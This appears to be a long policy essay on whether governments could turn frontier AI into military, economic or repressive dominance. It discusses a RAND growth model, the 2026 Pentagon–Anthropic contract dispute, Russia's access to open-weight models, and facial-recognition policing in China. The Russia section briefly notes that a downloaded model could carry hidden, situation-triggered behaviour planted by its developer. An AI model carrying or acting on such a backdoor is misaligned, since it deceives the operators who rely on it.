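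It could also start a war. If better security ruled out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that considers bombing a data centre, at the risk of nuclear war, because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might attack because it expected to keep the war small. Governments would need good intelligence and sound judgement to avoid such mistakes, so incompetence would make them dangerous here, even though it makes them seem harmless.

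Even so, temporary sabotage could be enough to stop a lead from being decisive. If a country were four months ahead, a rival could erase the lead by delaying that country's training by four months.

### RAND's model of an economic lead

A country might also win more slowly, by becoming so rich that no one could compete with it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models how this could happen between two groups of countries, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

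These gaps can widen one another. Better AI is useful for more tasks, so people use it more widely. Experience from wider use helps improve the AI, and the income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Meanwhile, knowledge spreads and the follower imitates the leader, which tends to close the gaps.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, two equations decide whether the leader pulls away. If x is the technology gap and z is the gap in use, they are:

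- rate of change of x = ax + bz
- rate of change of z = rx + cz

Here b measures how much wider use improves the technology, and r measures how much improving the technology widens its use. The numbers a and c measure how each gap would change on its own. A negative value means the gap would close. Even when a and c are both negative, the leader pulls away if b times r is greater than a times c.

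Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 20% a year if left alone, so a and c are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. If b and r are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below 0.04, so the follower catches up. If b and r are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, above 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its AI is not directly speeding up AI research. If a is positive, better AI directly speeds up AI research, and the gap always widens.

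Sytsma illustrates this with four scenarios that each begin with the same six-month head start. In the "scaling wall" scenario, the advantages fade quickly and the follower catches up. In the "stable gap" scenario, the leader stays ahead for 20 years, but by a limited amount. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, every gap widens rapidly. In the "development flywheel" scenario, AI does not accelerate its own development and is only about as productive as a person, but the leader still gains a comparable advantage in income because use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

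Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21% of the runs, the gap tended to close. In about 51%, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the other 28%, the gap widened so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

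AI accelerated its own development in 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap. Even in those runs, the leader took about ten years on average to get that far ahead.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by acting when the leader was five times as rich. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the gap in 93% of runs without self-accelerating AI, but in only about 12% of runs with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was much less effective. Acting early generally mattered more than acting forcefully.

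These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The value of a was equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five runs in eight assumed self-accelerating AI from the start. Sytsma had no historical evidence for b and r and used values anywhere from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that the leader keeps control of it.

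Sytsma does not claim that an economic advantage would let a country dominate others by force. A country with 100 times China's income would still have to worry about China's missiles, though it could afford far more sensors and interceptors than anyone can now.

The most important assumption for the dispute about competence is that the leader never starts at a disadvantage in using AI. This leaves out a country that invents advanced AI first but is slow to use it.

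### How slow fielding can cancel a technical lead

A country that leads in AI technology can still be behind in practice if it takes longer than its rival to field it. Its effective lead is its technical lead, plus the time its rival needs to field the technology, minus the time it needs itself.

Suppose the leader builds a new model four months before its rival builds an equal one. The leader's armed forces need 24 months to put the model to use, and the rival's need 12. The rival therefore fields its model 16 months after the leader built its own, and the leader fields its model eight months later. The leader's effective lead is 4 + 12 − 24, or −8 months.

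Self-accelerating research could reverse this, because the leader's laboratory can use the new model for AI research immediately, before the army has fielded it. Suppose this lets the leader build a second, much better model at month 6, while its rival takes until month 26. The leader takes 24 months to field a model and the rival takes 12, so the leader fields the second model at month 30, eight months before its rival. With these fielding times, the leader comes out ahead whenever its technical lead is more than 12 months, and here it is 20.

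But if the rival steals the second model two months after the leader builds it, the rival can field it at month 20 and will again be first.

| Illustrative case | Technical lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 months | 24 months | 12 months | −8 months |
| Second model, after research accelerates | 20 months | 24 months | 12 months | +8 months |
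| Second model, stolen after two months | 2 months | 24 months | 12 months | −10 months |

Even without theft, the acceleration might come too late for the leader. From month 16 to month 24, only the rival's forces would have the first model. If that model were good enough to be decisive, the rival could use it before the leader had fielded anything.

Some capabilities also take much longer to field than others. An intelligence agency might start using a new hacking tool within weeks, but a major American weapon programme typically takes more than a decade. The sensors and interceptors that might defeat a nuclear arsenal are much more like those programmes than like software. Unless AI also made them much faster to build, a rival would have years to add missiles or make its submarines quieter.

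## Whether a state can obtain frontier AI it cannot build

Many countries fly fighter jets they could not design, and the state-misuse argument requires something similar to be true of AI. As far as outsiders know, no government runs its own frontier project, so the argument's second premise, that a state can obtain advanced AI, depends on how a government could acquire a system made by a company.

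| Route | What the state must still be able to do | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Choose a product, pay for it and negotiate the terms | A supplier that refuses, export bans, sanctions |
| Legal compulsion | Write an order that courts will uphold, and check that the company obeys it | Courts, legislatures, a company based abroad |
| Privileged early access | Employ people who can test a new model within weeks | Developers that decline to take part |
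| Part-ownership | Appoint representatives who understand the company | Limited voting rights, other shareholders |
| Full takeover | Run the company and keep its researchers | Courts, resignations, cost |
| Theft | Get past the developer's security, then run the model | Better security, a shortage of chips |
| Open-weight models | Run the model and adapt it | A shortage of chips, developers that stop publishing |

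A government can compel, partly own or take over an AI company only if that company is within its reach, and frontier AI companies are mainly within reach of the United States and China. A government could also seize a foreign company's data centre on its own soil, as Amodei warns. Most other governments have to buy frontier AI, steal it or download it.

Buying is the least demanding way for a state to obtain frontier AI it cannot build. The Pentagon filled its GenAI.mil platform with commercial models without training one itself. But a buyer has to accept the supplier's terms. It also usually gets much the same model as other customers, so buying gives a state little advantage over anyone else who can buy.

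Early access and part-ownership also give a state less than they seem to. An agency that sees a model 30 days before release is at most 30 days ahead of the public, and the developer may already have had the model for months. A government with 5% of the shares might still have to ask for the model like any other customer.

A full takeover gives the state the model, the computers and the staff, though the staff may resign. An American president needs legal authority for it. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a law Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. Harry Truman had no such law when he seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

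### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Anthropic's Claude models is the best test so far of whether a company can refuse its own government. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Under its terms, the military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, while the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two bans.

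Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing law. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

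Amodei refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence. At about the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

In early March, Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. The day after he signed it, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him they were "very close".

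Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite conclusions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not first given the company a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

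The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law is broader and covers manipulation of a system by "any person", hostile or not. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law treated a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

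The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's order still blocks the wider ban, so the rest of the federal government can buy from Anthropic. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

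On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full appeals court if necessary. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be applied to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

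### How much the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits did not keep frontier AI from the Pentagon, though it seems to have caused the military some months of disruption. By mid-September, officials expected to have moved all their classified AI work to other suppliers by October, about seven months after Trump's order (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In the meantime, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

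Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If five companies could supply a government and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time. Real companies also watch one another, so punishing one may frighten the rest into agreeing. However, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

OpenAI's terms make the dispute harder to interpret. The company says its Pentagon contracts also rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished one supplier for conditions it accepts from another. That would fit Lin's finding that officials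 wanted to make an example of a critic. But Amodei, a competitor, called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, so he evidently thought it was weaker. Outsiders cannot tell whether he is right without knowing how the Pentagon uses the models.

Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its models were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, change the model or switch it off. A contract like that restrains officials who keep their word or fear the courts, but a president planning a coup could sign it and then break it. Training the model itself to refuse would be harder to get around, and the possibility of such training worried the majority in Washington.

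A company has more bargaining power if its model is much better than anything its rivals will supply. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying it. On 20 November, Michael was still telling CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its software to develop weapons or manage battles. By 1 December, Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams across the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

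But a large lead would also give a government more reason to use force. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but never did, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that depended on military contracts could hardly have held out for nine months.

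### What Washington requires and what it only requests

The American government took several other steps towards soft nationalisation in 2026, most of them voluntary. In May, Trump was about to sign an order that would have given the government 90 days to review powerful new models before release. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called him to argue that the review would slow American companies in their competition with China. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing by the NSA up to 30 days before release, but lets them decline.

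Three days later, Trump signed a directive on getting the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers and making sure they use it responsibly. He also told reporters that his team would look into giving the public a stake in AI companies. Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about the government buying shares, according to a NOTUS report cited by Reuters.

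Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that foreigners would distrust a company partly owned by the American government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. If he is right, a government stake would help Washington obtain AI but make it harder for American companies to sell it abroad. Simon Koser, who co-founded an AI start-up, expected national-security concerns to lead some European governments to prefer the French developer Mistral, with or without such a stake.

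On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police".

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a committee to coordinate federal work on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that its head is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. Michael is also one of its leaders. Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the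 announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon rule that AI contracts must allow any lawful use | 9 January | Binding on Pentagon buyers, but a company can decline the contract |
| Ban on Anthropic across the federal government | 27 February | Blocked by the California court |
| Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work | March | Binding, with a rehearing request pending when last reported |
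| Review of new models before release | 2 June | Voluntary for developers |
| Directive on military and intelligence use | 5 June | An instruction to the government's own agencies |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Coordinates agencies and makes recommendations under existing powers |
| Government shareholding | Talks by June | A proposal |

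The binding measures mostly control how the government buys and uses AI. None of those in the table appears to require a developer to hand over a model it does not want to sell. Congress could give the government more power or less, but the military AI bills introduced so far would mostly restrict it. For instance, MeriTalk reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance, or for lethal drone strikes that no human had explicitly authorised.

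### Absorption without nationalisation

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments will get control of frontier AI whatever the law currently allows. States first established themselves by disarming warlords and aristocrats, he writes, and they have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each new technology that threatened it, such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He sees AI that can attack critical infrastructure as another such threat, so he expects states to absorb it too.

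Leicht thinks the process begins without any new law. Officials ask developers for a say in security decisions, and the developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Anthropic negotiated at length with the administration before it released Fable 5, though no law required it to. Officials can then ask harder questions, such as whether a customer might get around a model's safeguards or a spy might steal the model. Companies can only answer that this is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht does not expect that to satisfy an intelligence agency.

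States have sometimes failed to control a technology. Early modern governments could not stop the printing press from spreading, and the American government largely failed to keep strong encryption out of private hands in the 1990s. Leicht replies that modern states are much more powerful than early modern ones. AI is also easier to control than encryption because it depends on large data centres, enormous investment and the government's goodwill. A government could even use the best AI to watch for anyone building a rival system, which might make its control permanent.

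Others think formal nationalisation is too clumsy to happen. The blogger jhallard doubted that a government could take over a frontier company without ruining what made it valuable, and Altman said a government project did not look likely. These doubts are reasonable, but Leicht's argument does not depend on a takeover. Private companies built most of America's tanks, missiles and supercomputers, and the government controlled them through contracts, secrecy rules and export bans.

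Leicht seems right about the direction of change. Sacks, a venture capitalist, used to run AI policy, and now the head of the intelligence agencies does. But Leicht may be wrong about how far the change will go. A few phone calls were enough to cut Trump's review period from 90 days to 30, which possibly saved the developers a lot of trouble. Lin blocked most of the ban on Anthropic. Anyone with a credit card could still use some of the world's best models in December 2026.

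A government needs only access to frontier AI to dominate its own people, and the US government already has that access. Dominating other states would probably also require keeping that AI from them, which would take the much tighter control that Leicht predicts.

### China's hold over its companies

The Chinese government already has much of that control without owning the companies. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The Communist Party has committees inside the large technology companies, and state bodies have bought small special shares, which can come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

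A Chinese company that refused to let the army use its model for two purposes would have little hope of winning in court. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Anthropic, by contrast, sued the US government in March 2026 and still held a record share sale in November.

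These powers let the Chinese government obtain whatever Chinese companies have, but not the better models that American companies have. The Chinese government has also let its companies publish most of their best models, and as long as it does, anyone can obtain those models, including the American and Russian governments.

### Russia as the hard case

Russia is the hardest case for the second premise because its government clearly wants advanced AI, but no Russian company is near the frontier. The best-known Russian models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which makes GigaChat, and the search company Yandex. Some Russian companies build on Chinese models. For instance, the online bank T-Bank based its T-Pro models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

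A lack of computing power is the main obstacle to building something better. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and no Russian factory can make them. Yandex's largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, had about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips when it opened in 2021. Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 newer ones. Smugglers get some restricted chips into Russia through third countries, but probably not enough to train a frontier model.

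Russia has also lost many of the people who could build one. In December 2022, its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024, kept a group of engineers abroad, and now rents computing power to Western AI companies under the name Nebius.

However, running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes. Eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy, so Chervonenkis alone could hold about 200. If each copy handled 50 tasks at once, Chervonenkis could work on about 10,000 tasks simultaneously. This is much smaller than Amodei's "country of geniuses", but a security service could do a lot with it.

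Russia could use an open-weight model to sort through its citizens' telephone calls or to attack computers abroad. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, a target that had not yet installed the latest security fixes would be vulnerable even if its government had better AI.

Downloading an open model gives Russia no head start, because its rivals can download the same model. If open models are six months behind the best closed ones, Russia would have to put each model to use more than six months faster than the United States does to gain an effective lead. Its army has adapted quickly in parts of the war in Ukraine, but that is limited evidence about the rest of the Russian state.

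Russian spies could also try to steal a closed model, and they are good at this kind of work. In 2020, they got into several American government departments through a SolarWinds software update and went unnoticed for months. But a stolen model would at first be only a few months ahead of the ones Russia can download for free, and it would have to run on the same scarce chips. Theft would be worth much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models or fell further behind.

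Russia's dependence on foreign models also carries the risks that Putin has warned about. Foreigners could switch off a rented service, though not a model running on Russian computers. But the developer of a downloaded model could have trained it to behave differently in certain situations. To find such hidden behaviour, Russia would need the kind of specialists who have been leaving the country.

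## Whether AI would make up for weak institutions

A government would gain power from a frontier model only if it could put the model to use. The capacity objection is that most governments would do this badly. But that objection is based on the officials and offices governments have now, and a good enough AI might replace many of them.

### Officials who need no persuading

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what would happen if governments had AI that matched the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. The three researchers expect "artificial bureaucrats", AI agents that could exercise judgement like an experienced official. For instance, a group of agents might take over a policy analyst's job. One would read the licensing rules, another would check the case law, and a third would contact outsiders for missing data.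 A human administrator would then approve or reject the result.

If this worked, it would answer much of the capacity objection. A ministry that could not pay enough to attract good analysts could run as many AI analysts as its computers allowed. A country short of planners, auditors or logistics officers would not need a generation to train them. Russia, which has lost many programmers, might gain more than the United States, though it has far fewer computers to run the agents on.

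AI might also be easier to command than officials. Officials are supposed to carry out other people's decisions, but many have their own aims, such as protecting a budget or avoiding blame. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could pass a legislature's wishes to agencies more reliably. A minister would not have to win over a resentful department or wait for its senior staff to retire.

The same obedience would remove a protection against unlawful orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse such orders or carry them out slowly. It argues that AI companies probably couldn't step in, partly because government contracts often forbid them from keeping any data on how officials use their models.

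Still, obedient AI workers would be of little use to a government that gave them bad orders. In the tax ministry that rewarded managers for closing cases, AI would only help them close small cases faster. The AI might be able to explain why the target was a bad one, but the minister would have to ask, and then overrule whoever had chosen the target.

### What AI may not supply

Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tried using AI to detect fraud. The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department acted against them slowly and inconsistently. It had no clear procedure for following up a flagged firm.

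Better AI could draft such a procedure in minutes, but someone with authority would still have to adopt it, and several offices might have to agree on who would do the work. Bullock and colleagues hope that AI agents could bargain on behalf of agencies, for instance over budgets. That should help when agencies disagree because they lack information, but when they want the same money, each could use its own AI to argue for more.

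Governments also have to choose what to buy, test it and get factories to make it. This work can take up most of a project, as it did with Covid vaccines. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The trials and manufacturing took most of a year, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Even a brilliant AI could have saved at most two days on the design.

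The time AI would save a weapon programme depends on how much of the work it can speed up. Suppose a programme takes ten years without AI, with each step following the last, and AI does 60% of the work ten times faster. Those six years shrink to 0.6, the other four stay the same, and the programme takes 4.6 years. If AI can do 90% of the work, also ten times faster, the programme takes 1.9 years.

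| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total if AI is ten times faster | Total if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years |
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year |

If a programme takes T years and AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the new total is T × (1 − p + p/s). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Increasing s soon makes little difference, because the work that AI doesn't speed up still takes T × (1 − p) years.

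AI could make a badly run government much faster without helping it catch up with a better-run rival. Suppose two governments each need six years of desk work for a programme, but approvals, tests and production take another four years in one and two in the other. Without AI, the slower government takes ten years and the faster one eight. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster for both, they take 4.6 and 2.6 years. The slower government is still two years behind, and it now takes 77% longer than its rival, compared with 25% before.

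Governments can reduce the minimum time a project takes, however. The American government shortened the wait for Covid vaccines by paying companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished. A dictator can also abolish approvals or skip tests, at the risk of fielding something that does not work. AI might eventually run factories and replace some physical tests with simulations, which would let it speed up a larger share of the work. The capacity objection would then be much weaker, but that requires capable robots and accurate simulations as well as software that can do office work.

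### Slow adoption and the rush that may follow

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that slow adoption may lead to a dangerous rush, even though the capacity objection makes slow adoption sound reassuring.

She begins by arguing that the American federal government was falling behind private companies in using AI. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. She blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated procurement, old computer systems, legal requirements and poor incentives, since an official who tries something new takes a risk for little reward. AI also needs well-organised data, which many agencies lack.

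She expects the gap to grow. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience, both of which make the next system easier to adopt. Faster progress would also mean that the same delay leaves a slow adopter further behind.

Meanwhile, the pressure to automate would build. After a crisis or a conspicuous failure, agencies might rush to adopt AI without enough testing or security. By then the systems would probably be more powerful and more able to act by themselves, so mistakes would be more dangerous. There might also be fewer suppliers, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. Its staff would have had little practice overseeing AI. Vaintrob thinks gradual adoption is much safer, because agencies can learn while the stakes are lower.

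She wants people to prepare for two scenarios in particular. In one, the government's capacity collapses and it can hardly respond to AI. In the other, it adopts AI late and fast. For the second, she suggests emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow, and a few simple safeguards that officials would still follow in a crisis. A comment on the LessWrong version of *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that agencies would have to adopt the outside solutions too. Approvals, procurement and training might then take as long as they would for anything the government built itself.

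That objection is a good one, but it also casts some doubt on the rush itself, because a crisis will not produce sudden automation if approvals and training can't be hurried. The Pentagon's experience suggests that at least some of this work can be hurried, since GenAI.mil reached a million users in two months once leaders wanted it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption has sped up in recent years but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

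### A state too strong or too weak

Uneven adoption could endanger freedom in two ways at once. Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and the rest of society are about equally powerful. A state that becomes too strong turns into a "despotic Leviathan" that crushes its opponents, while one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect rights.

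AI could push a country out of the corridor on the despotic side by making it cheap to watch people and enforce every rule. Many laws are tolerable partly because governments don't always enforce them. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that let cars roll through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police mostly let them. A government that could catch every such offence would have grounds to arrest almost anyone it disliked.

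Private groups might instead adopt AI much faster than the state. They could use it to hide money in complicated financial structures, invent convincing false identities or organise on a scale that officials could not track. A state that could not enforce its laws against them would become irrelevant to much of what happened in its country. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is.

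A government could become despotic and still fail to restrain powerful companies, because its abilities do not all improve together. Vaintrob reports that the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. If that pattern lasted, the United States could have formidable soldiers and spies but regulators who could not understand what the AI companies were doing.

### Why repression takes less skill than conquest

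A government that wants to conquer another country needs weapons that work together, supplies that arrive on time and a plan that survives an intelligent enemy. A failure in any one of these can ruin the campaign. Repression is less vulnerable to single failures, because a government can install ready-made cameras one city at a time, and a failure in one city does not undo the work in the others. It already holds photographs of most adults, and it can frighten people who are not sure whether the cameras work.

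The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether local police bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduced unrest. The researchers used news reports to find 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

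Unrest led prefectures, which are areas smaller than provinces, to buy more police AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), its purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest they could predict from the weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger estimated effect of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

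Police bought more AI where they expected trouble, which made it harder to tell whether the AI worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually made unrest more likely had less effect where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better government in places with more police AI.

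After buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the people a repressive government needs, at least for patrols.

The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. In two of the four main versions of the analysis, the reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer. The unrest counts come from news reports about a country that censors its press, though Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and they get similar results for more and less sensitive events. They also say they are not claiming that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

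Their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provinces, which made up almost 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where surveillance has gone furthest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores for the Uyghur population. It says surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously.

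Repression also helped the Chinese AI industry. Companies that won their first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 49% more software products within two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A foreign government could buy tools that Chinese police had already paid to develop, even if it couldn't make similar ones itself.

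### The autocrat's information problem

AI could also make autocrats worse at governing. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) point out in *Spirals of Delusion* that every government needs to know whether its policies are working. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties complain when policies fail. An autocrat silences many of these people and has to rely on statistics from officials, who have good reason to make the results look better than they are.

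In early 2020, officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. After an earlier epidemic, China had built an online system for reporting diseases, but the local authorities did not use it, so no amount of computing power in Beijing could have found the outbreak in its data.

Farrell and colleagues worry that AI trained on such data would repeat a ruler's prejudices back to him and make them seem mathematically objective. Suppose it learns from arrest records who is likely to be a dissident. If the police have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, the system will direct them towards that group, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but people who notice it there can complain in public with some hope of success.

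The essay supported its argument with examples, which a co-author called "plausibility claims" in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). He pointed to a better test by the political scientist Eddie Yang. An abstract of that work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that in an experiment with data on Chinese censorship, AI became less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Frightened people hide what they think, so the AI has less to learn from.

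A government can get some of the missing data abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that posts from X or Facebook could to some extent help a censorship system recognise dissent, but users at home keep inventing new puns and euphemisms. Yang also warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. The 2022 essay predates ChatGPT, and a modern model trained on much of the internet probably needs fewer local examples to recognise a political joke.

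Even with more data, a ruler would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to punish someone. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), a ruler who sets the threshold low will punish many innocent people and cause a backlash, while one who sets it high will miss real threats. Suppose the secret police are looking for 10,000 dissidents among 50 million adults. If a higher threshold wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 but caught half the dissidents, the list would have about 5,000 innocent people and 5,000 dissidents. That is far more usable than a list with 500,000 innocent people, but the other 5,000 dissidents would remain free. A ruler who does not mind punishing innocent people can set a lower threshold, at least until those people become angry enough to resist.

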